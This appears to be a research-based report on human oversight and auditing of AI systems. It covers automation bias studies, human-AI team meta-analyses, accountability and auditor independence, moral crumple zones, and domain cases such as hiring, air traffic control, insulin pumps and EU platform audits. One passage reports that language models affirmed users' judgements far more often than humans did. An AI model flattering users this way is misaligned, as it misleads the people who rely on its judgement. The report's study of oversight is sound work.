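People may also accept an error they are able to see. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise supposedly marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers only had to count. The teachers saw work that deserved either 8 or 2, and the researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grader.

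When a mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks ended up further from the fair one if they thought an AI, rather than a human, had given it. The average gap was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% effect from a regression, though the simple difference between those averages is 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers let more of the AI grader's harsh marks stand even though they rated it lower overall than a human colleague.

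Evidence of lost skill is more recent. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, the doctors were gradually losing the skill they needed to notice the AI's mistakes.

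### Doctors and a failing heart-sound program

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a program stops working. They asked 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with a program's help. The researchers said the program had been 96% accurate in validation.

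The researchers had edited the program's recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and 0% for the last ten. During those last ten, the program also displayed a picture of one recording while playing another, as an extra sign of a fault.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed the wrong advice about 42% of the time in that block. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

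Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", meant to make people think for themselves. Their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings hadn't become harder. But they were less accurate after seeing the recommendations than before. In the last block their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, which is too large to conclude that judging first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

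Participants in this group also became less confident in their first judgements, although these were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the program.

In the last three blocks, the participants were more accurate than the program, so they must have rejected some of its errors. In the first block, however, they scored only 81% with a program that was right 90% of the time. Working with a bad program also made them less accurate.

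A real fault might develop more slowly than this one, or come and go. Doctors would also have the patient in front of them and other test results, which might help them notice it. Fatigue and time pressure would make them less likely to notice.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

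When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, included in this analysis, show the contrast well because they used the same interface for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. In signal detection terms, such people would have the sensitivity to reject the AI's errors without rejecting too many of its right answers.

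The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone.

These averages are a reason not to assume that adding a human check will improve accuracy, but some checks may still be worthwhile. Most experiments count all errors equally, whereas a reviewer who wrongly changes ten harmless outputs may be worth having if she stops one that would have killed someone.

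### Overseers and discrimination

Reviewers find unfairness even harder to detect than inaccuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending. In it, 1,411 professionals from Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

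Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told people using the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally willing to follow both programs, so they showed no sensitivity to the difference between fair and unfair advice. They didn't follow either program very closely. Even when the overall grades of two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. But even this limited influence changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone had favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program it became a preference for men. The generic program also turned choices against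 Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following whichever program they had. But the generic program also shifted their choices toward its recommendations, so both tendencies seem to have been present. An organisation therefore can't assume that staff who often ignore a biased system are protecting people from its bias.

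### Where people did correct wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating the highest-risk reports.

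A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been records. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

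Staff were often right to be suspicious. After an investigation, more than half of the families whose scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff also took the tool into account, investigating 71% of the highest-risk reports after its introduction, up from 58%.

They were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated the family in 66% of all the reports the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and in 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

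De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why staff did so well, but they offer plausible reasons. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The participants in the heart-sound trial had only a recording, a picture and a few facts about the patient. Separate evidence lets reviewers form their own judgement, and without it they have little to compare the system's output with. New staff who have always had a score may be worse at forming their own judgement, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

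De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown its inputs, which implies that staff had been compensating for it without knowing it was there.

People don't always trust AI too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a few mistakes.

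### Which remedies help

Remedies can raise reviewers' sensitivity, change their threshold or give them fewer outputs to check.

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reviewers can see faulty reasoning | Weak alone, more promising with feedback |
| Uncertainty displays | Reviewers look harder at doubtful outputs | No clear average benefit |
| Independent first judgement | The output can't shape the reviewer's first opinion | Mixed, with no gain in the heart-sound trial |
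| Training and feedback | Reviewers learn where the system fails | Promising, but mostly correlational |
| Limits on workload | Reviewers have time to look properly | Plausible, with few direct tests |

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation, but the studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

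Feedback might account for some of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and separated experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case from those in which they didn't. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation may persuade people until they can find out how often it is wrong.

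No experiment in that analysis randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the difference could have another cause. Feedback is also hard to arrange in many jobs. A lender, for example, finds out whether applicants will repay only if it approves them.

**Uncertainty displays** tell the reviewer how confident the system is in each output. They also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but an organisation can still use confidence scores to decide which outputs people should see.

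The heart-sound trial found no benefit from asking people for an independent first judgement, although Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues note that the practice might still preserve diagnostic skill, but would take more time. The AI could also help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that people using such a system kept a threshold close to the one they had without AI.

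Training can include outputs that the trainer knows are wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. A warning is simpler, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that people who hear about the risk of error absorb less of an AI's bias. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment were warned about discrimination, and the biased program still influenced them. A warning may also just make people object more often, so tests of warnings should count false alarms as well as errors caught.

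**Limits on workload** have indirect support. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. Reviewers don't always limit their own work sensibly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people oversaw an AI that graded exams, and most began by regrading every exam themselves. Some later proposed concentrating on exams where a mistake seemed likely or would matter most, such as those with no points or full points, or those the student failed by a few points.

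Choosing well which outputs to review can greatly reduce the number of errors that remain. Suppose a confidence score picks out 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. Reviewers with the same hit and false-alarm rates would fix 10 or 11 errors and make 8 or 9 correct outputs wrong. About 18 errors would remain, compared with 104 when they checked everything, and they would review a tenth as many outputs. With more time for each output, they might also get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

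How much review a system needs depends on how well it separates its doubtful outputs from the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audit patient records. Two were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's.

An organisation can go further and give people and AI separate parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work this way compared more favourably with the better of people alone or AI alone than other combinations did. That finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis, which had only three experiments with a division of labour planned in advance, found no significant gain. Selective review also misses any errors in the outputs that nobody reads, which in the example means five errors among 900 outputs.

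## Making someone answer for the findings

An audit finding changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Diakopoulos writes that whoever receives an audit's results must work to understand and use them. An organisation will find it harder to ignore the results if it has to reply to somebody about them.

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Researchers who study algorithms have largely adopted the definition of accountability from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union. In this definition, an actor is a person or organisation that has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, used the definition to organise the research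 on algorithmic accountability, after narrowing 242 articles to 93 core works.

Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor is merely volunteering information. Consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and the forum (the body the actor answers to) doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement but usually relies on parliament to force a change. Publishing data isn't enough for accountability, since nobody in particular has to examine it.

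Suppose a city's benefits agency buys a program that flags claimants for fraud investigations, and the agency stops their payments while it investigates. Outside auditors find that the program mistakes seasonal workers' uneven earnings for undeclared income.

| Element | At the benefits agency | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agency, which uses the program, and the vendor, which built it | Each blames the other |
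| Forum | A city council committee | The auditors post their report online and address it to nobody |
| Duty to explain | The agency must reply in writing within 14 days | The agency can ignore the report |
| Questions | The committee can summon officials and demand records | The agency sends a prepared statement and the matter ends there |
| Judgement | The committee decides whether the agency acted acceptably | No member understands the agency's answer |
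| Consequences | The council can cut off the program's funding | The committee can only make recommendations |

It is often difficult to tell who should answer for a finding because one organisation builds the system and another uses it. Wieringa reports a useful argument that the more choices a developer withholds from users, the greater its share of the responsibility. If the agency couldn't change how the program treats uneven earnings, the vendor should explain that rule. The agency would still have to explain why it bought the program and why it stops payments before anyone has investigated.

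The choice of forum can matter even more. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that linked official records to look for welfare fraud, only in what it called "problem neighbourhoods". The data protection authority and the Council of State both criticised its legislation, but they could only advise. Parliament didn't have to answer them, and both houses passed the legislation without a debate in 2014. Civil society groups later requested documents, received little explanation and sued. In February 2020 a court upheld a similar objection, ruling that the legislation violated the right to privacy because it didn't strike a fair balance.

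### From the finding to the remedy

Suppose the program flagged 1,500 seasonal workers last year. The auditors checked a random 200 of them and found that it had misread the earnings of 60, or 30%, which suggests about 450 people in all.

The auditors first rate the severity of the finding on a scale they agreed on with the council beforehand. They consider how many people the fault affects, how badly, and whether the agency can undo the harm. Here they choose the highest rating, because someone who goes weeks without income may lose their home.

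The finding then needs a named owner whom the committee can question. The agency chooses the head of its fraud unit. She can't rewrite the vendor's code, but she can tell her staff to disregard the flags, and the agency's contract should let her demand that the vendor fix it.

Her deadline should depend on how fast the harm is growing. At last year's rate, the program wrongs about nine seasonal workers a week, so a 90-day deadline would allow about 110 more cases. She should suspend the program for seasonal workers immediately and give the vendor the 90 days to repair it. The council could also decide in advance that the whole program stops if she doesn't reply in time. Otherwise, an agency that wants to keep using the program has a reason not to reply.

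People who didn't make the repair should test it on several hundred new cases, because the vendor might have corrected only the 60 known files and left the faulty rule in place. Later audits are also worthwhile. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI policy can learn from audits in other industries, notes that repeated audits showed Facebook's job and housing advertisements were still discriminating after the company indicated this would stop.

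The agency then publishes the finding, its reply and the results of the new test. But it still owes money to the people it harmed, and the audit has identified only 60 of them. The other 390 or so are among 1,300 files that nobody has checked. Checking them all, at 20 minutes per file, would take about 430 hours. An estimated rate is enough to justify a repair, but the agency needs names before it can repay anyone. The agency should also delete the false flags, in case another department treats them as evidence of fraud.

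### Complaints and appeals

A claimant shouldn't have to wait for an audit to get her payments back. To contest the flag, she has to know that a program produced it and what information it used, and she has to reach someone who can reverse the decision, ideally while her payments continue. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* argues that the oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act can also serve as a form of contestation. A claimant who appeals would then be taking part in human oversight herself, although the term usually suggests officials supervising a machine.

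An appeal fixes one case. If an agency records the reasons for appeals, ten similar appeals in a month could trigger an audit. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, like those for drugs and aviation, so that regulators can direct scarce auditors to the most likely problems. They cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' performance at later inspections.

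Complaints are a poor guide to where harm is greatest, however, because some people complain less than others. Raji and colleagues report that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to the city. Suppose 10% of wronged claimants complain in one district and 1% in another. Fifty complaints from the first district and five from the second would each represent 500 wronged people, but an agency that counted complaints would send its auditors to the first. Such an agency therefore also needs some random audits.

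People harmed by an algorithm may also lack the words to explain what it did. A complaint form should only require them to describe what happened to them, and the auditors should work out the cause.

### What other industries have learned about auditors

Raji and colleagues compare 13 US audit schemes, ranging from companies' checks of their own pollution to government inspections of nursing homes. Ten use third parties, and in six of those the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. All six require accredited auditors, but only two, for financial statements and for California's greenhouse gas reports, require some form of auditor rotation.

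The best evidence is about who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Letting the audited party choose its auditor has a similar effect to letting it pay. Car owners who can choose their vehicle inspector favour lenient ones, which gives every inspector a reason to be lenient.

An auditor that sells other services to the same client has another conflict of interest. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and many people blame Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client for accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. The scandal led Congress to create a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

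Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. But the evidence for mandatory rotation is mixed, because an auditor who stays longer understands the company better. That understanding could matter in AI audits, where an auditor might need months to learn how a large platform's data fits together.

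| Other design choices | What studies found | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code; training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent | Strong |
| Unannounced visits | Patients found English hospitals cleaner during inspection periods, which suggests that hospitals prepared for inspectors | Moderate |
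| Detailed rules | Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors under stricter rules, but too much detail can encourage box-ticking | Mixed |
| Publishing results | Food businesses complied better in one study, but other disclosure schemes had no such effect | Mixed |
| State licensing | Tighter licensing usually made no clear difference to the quality of accountants or dentists | Weak |

Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or a central fund should pay them. They also want an oversight board that could discipline auditors and might ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the design choices may depend on one another, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

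The findings about pay probably apply best to AI audits that measure something definite, such as how often a program misreads income. An accurate audit of stereotypes is harder to define, but an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract would still have a reason to overlook them.

### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

According to Diakopoulos, how much internal auditors help accountability depends on their unit's power and independence. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal auditors may also concentrate on what worries customers and regulators. A company that makes policing software, for example, will naturally listen to the police, though residents may have different concerns.

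Contracted auditors are sometimes less independent than they look. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit in which the auditors reviewed its documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues argue that a contracted audit may be no different in practice from an internal one when the company chooses and pays the auditor and controls both scope and access, and little is required afterwards.

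Independent auditors can choose their own questions, but the company they audit may oppose them. Facebook demanded that New York University researchers stop studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Yet outsiders sometimes find what official testers miss. The US standards institute NIST tested face recognition programs for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

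An organisation can have internal auditors test a system continuously and independent auditors check their conclusions. But Diakopoulos points out that outsiders can examine a system before launch only if the company invites them or the law requires it.

Who should pay for audits is still an open question in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside assessment of the leading AI companies, sets out several levels of assurance and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. For companies whose systems change often, it also covers continuous assurance rather than reliance on a single inspection.

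### Confidentiality and security

Companies object that outside auditors could leak trade secrets or customers' personal data. Giving auditors copies of a model's parameters also creates another place for thieves to steal them from. A government may argue that fraudsters would exploit a published description of its methods, as the Dutch government did about SyRI.

These are good reasons to limit what auditors publish, but weaker reasons to deny them access. All 13 schemes that Raji and colleagues studied give auditors some access to confidential information. NIST tests companies' face recognition programs through a special interface, without taking possession of the models. Accreditation bodies can also vet auditors and expel any who sell a company's secrets.

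Diakopoulos adds that auditors' access should match the question they are trying to answer. Having a language model's parameters helps auditors find out whether further training could remove its safeguards, but they don't need parameters to compare a lender's approval rates for two groups.

A company that gives auditors access may also control what they see. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of inspections in which the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Auditors should therefore choose their own test cases and be able to compare the system's answers with records from real use.

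Regulators can also delay or restrict publication. The US board that inspects financial auditors doesn't publish the defects it finds in a firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix defects, but it would be a poor rule for the benefits agency, whose claimants need to know at once that they can get their money back. The agency could tell them immediately and withhold only the details that would help someone cheat the program.

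### The moral crumple zone

Pressure to hold somebody responsible can put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite a recurring blockage.

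Elish doesn't claim that operators in such cases do nothing wrong. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash failed to watch the road. But Uber's software also misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking, which investigators expected would have stopped the car in time, was disabled while that software ran. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

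Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident, which is a good reason to decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

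*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a newer version of this problem, in which a medical chatbot recommends drugs that a patient shouldn't take and the hospital's nurse gets the blame for not catching the error. To prevent this, the hospital could write down which errors she must catch and check that she has the information, time and authority to do so. If she can't see the patient's other prescriptions, whoever designed her job that way should remain responsible for dangerous combinations. The same rule makes it harder for powerful people to avoid blame. For example, the head of the fraud unit can suspend the program, so she should answer for leaving it on.

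In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a lack of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, but a support system limited some participants to four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participants did.

Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options didn't differ significantly from those with six. Only the one-option group made better decisions, as expected, because the support system had left them just the correct action in the first nine rounds. The participants weren't professional overseers and no real drone was at risk, so people might feel differently after a real accident. Feeling responsible isn't the same as being responsible. Faas and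 colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which give an overseer something to click but no way to prevent the harm.

### Relationships around the system

An overseer who works alone may not know enough to use her authority well, even if she has enough of it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that effective oversight depends on relationships among people as well as on the relationship between one person and a machine. Banks cites research in fields such as radiology and policing that suggests professionals develop expertise by interacting with others. The paper identifies three important relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

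Caseworkers at the benefits agency who discussed their cases over lunch might notice the problem with seasonal workers before any auditor did. A developer could tell them how the program averages income, and a claimant could explain why a fruit picker earns nothing in January.

Banks worries that AI will make these conversations rarer, because a confident score or a well-written answer gives people less reason to consult a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. Professionals who get used to being affirmed may become less willing to hear criticism from one another.

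This is a plausible account of how overseers learn, but it comes from research on expertise in general, and Banks doesn't test whether closer relationships lead to fewer harmful decisions. It also seems to conflict with the evidence that auditors become lenient with companies they know well. An organisation can have some overseers who work closely with the vendor and others who keep their distance. The benefits agency's caseworkers could meet the vendor's developers every month, while a city fund pays for auditors whom neither the agency nor the vendor has chosen.

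## Adapting the process to different domains

The benefits agency had weeks to answer its auditors and could repay the people it had wronged, while an air traffic controller may have only minutes, and nobody can undo a collision. Named owners and written deadlines are useful in both domains, but most of the rest of the process has to differ. Seven features of a domain should shape the design of its oversight process.

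| Feature | Design choice it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Whether people approve outputs, interrupt the system or set limits in advance | A rejected job application can wait a day for review, but two converging aircraft can't |
| Reversibility | How sure people must be before they stop the system | A patient who suspects an insulin overdose should pause the pump first and investigate afterwards |
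| Whether the right answer becomes known | What evidence reviewers use and whether they can learn from mistakes | Radar shows where an aircraft went, but an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked |
| Volume of outputs | Whether people look at every output, a sample or only totals | A controller can consider each recommended route, but nobody can watch every video in a feed |
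| Expertise needed | Who can review and how much training they need | Teenagers can describe their own feeds, but only trained controllers can judge a flight path |
| Who is affected | Who helps set the standard and who can complain | Rejected applicants rarely learn what the software got wrong |
| Legal duties | The minimum records and audits, and who can order a stop | Aviation software needs certification before use |

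Gaube and colleagues add that overseers will intervene less if they must do so often, if it takes great effort, or if it risks disruption. Three of the cases below come from forms the researchers completed using the template they also applied to head-CT scans.

### Hiring

In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview.

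Poor audio makes transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English. If the software transcribes "I managed nine nurses" as "I damaged nine purses", it scores an answer the applicant never gave.

The hiring manager has a tool that warns of poor audio and a high word error rate, the share of words the software got wrong. A technician watches a dashboard of technical and fairness measures, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems are unfair. The form doesn't mention that the warning tool can only estimate the word error rate, because calculating it requires a correct transcript, which a new applicant's recording doesn't come with. The estimates may be worst for the accents that the software handles worst. The employer could check the estimates by having people transcribe a random sample of recordings.

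The manager may ignore a score and assess the applicant herself. She is supposed to judge for every applicant whether the score is fit to use, but watching ten minutes of video for each of 2,000 applicants would take 333 hours. She will probably open the files with high scores, so the most likely failure is that a good applicant gets a low score and nobody opens the file, a mistake that later feedback won't reveal. A better design would have her assess 100 randomly chosen low scorers without seeing their scores, which would take about 17 hours. An annual bias audit like the one New York's Local Law 144 requires wouldn't replace this check, since it compares applicants by sex and race but not by first language.

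Gaube and colleagues report that documenting the roles exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. They don't say which two, but the technician and the compliance officers are likely candidates because both look for unfair results and can switch the scoring off. However, the completed form still leaves everyone to intervene at their own discretion. The employer could fix this by requiring the technician to switch the scoring off when the gap between native and other speakers passes a set limit, and letting only the compliance officers switch it back on.

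### Air traffic control

Each air traffic controller directs the aircraft in one sector of airspace and hands them over to the next sector's controller. Software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of possible collisions and recommends new routes. Aircraft can't stop in the air while someone reviews a recommendation, so the reviewer has to be the controller who is already directing them.

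Air traffic controllers compare the software's output with radar, flight records and what pilots tell them. They can accept a recommendation, adjust it, reject it, or switch off a function and work manually. The software may resolve one conflict by creating another, or it may lack information the controller has. Supervisors watch several sectors and can split a busy one or merge two quiet ones. Managing workload this way protects oversight, because an overloaded controller has less time to question a recommendation.

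In air traffic control, radar shows within half an hour whether a forecast flight path was correct. Collision warnings are harder to check because once a controller reroutes an aircraft, nobody learns whether it would have come too close to the other one. Engineers therefore need logs of the wind estimates and route calculations behind each warning, and tools to replay the situation.

Serious incidents are the main measure of safety, but they are too rare to be the only one, so organisations also log software errors that caused no incident. Many run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they use it. Even then, by the rule of three, 3,000 simulated conflicts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 1,000.

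Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor as two ways real-time oversight can fail here. Heavy workload makes unclear responsibility more dangerous, because a controller is most likely to assume that the supervisor has noticed a problem when there is no time to ask. Deciding beforehand how many aircraft trigger a split would mean they don't have to discuss it when they are busy.

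### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose and an algorithm adjusts the background insulin that a pump delivers, often while the user sleeps. The user enters what she eats and approves the mealtime doses. Too much insulin can cause seizures or unconsciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

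The person at risk is also the main overseer, although a parent or school nurse may do the job for a child. She sees her glucose trend and how much insulin is still active, and she can feel symptoms such as shaking. She can also prick her finger for a separate reading, which helps when the sensor is wrong. For example, lying on the sensor can make it report a false low.

A patient overseeing her own automated insulin pump can override a dose, change the target or turn the automation off, but she can't take back insulin already delivered. The form lists alarm fatigue and trusting the system too much over physical symptoms as expected problems. Worse, low glucose can leave her unconscious, and louder alarms won't help her then. Alarms should also reach a second person, and the pump needs dose limits that work when nobody responds.

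Clinicians review the accumulated data every quarter, and manufacturers look for faults across many users. A setting that caused two lows a week would cause about 26 before the next quarterly review, so the clinic should also have a rule for contacting patients between visits. Without a compliance layer, the form also wouldn't list who could order a recall if a software update began to cause overdoses.

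### Social media feeds

An audit of a social media feed has to examine what different users receive over days or weeks. A teenager may be unharmed by one video about dieting but harmed by 200 in a fortnight, and reviewers who judge videos one at a time can't detect that harm. They also couldn't keep up with the volume. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) cites TikTok's figure of 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated in one year, or about 207,000 a day.

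The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company pays for its own audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to one. Even so, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and 19 of the 21 services with published reports in the 2025 round received negative opinions.

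*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors reached their conclusions in four reports from the first round of audits. It covers three duties that depend on how algorithms behave. Ernst & Young audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared outputs before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that users could easily reach the setting | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
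| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no method or figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Target no ads by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter for banned keywords |

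The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and inspecting a system at one moment. These methods can establish that a setting exists, but not whether the feed returns to its old pattern a week after someone changes the setting, or whether advertisers reach people with an illness by targeting their other interests. Under the test for Facebook and Instagram, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date would count as an adult.

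TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while YouTube received a positive one for a claim with no published figures. If admitting gaps in the evidence leads to a worse result, auditors have a reason to look less closely. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. They also recommend auditing with simulated users as a supplement, and they develop that method themselves.

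Three of the four ran such an audit with other colleagues. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created pairs of TikTok accounts with the same interest and gender, one for a user aged 16 or 17 and the other for a user aged 20 or 21. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and saved matching videos. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on the feed, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. Both accounts in a pair ran at the same time from Germany, so news or the time of day couldn't explain a difference in what they were shown.

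The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that neither the software nor the human checkers could classify reliably. The beauty, fitness and gaming pairs saw 7,095 videos. An AI model labelled 1,346 of them as advertising, and its labels for the type of ad matched those of two human checkers about 90% of the time.

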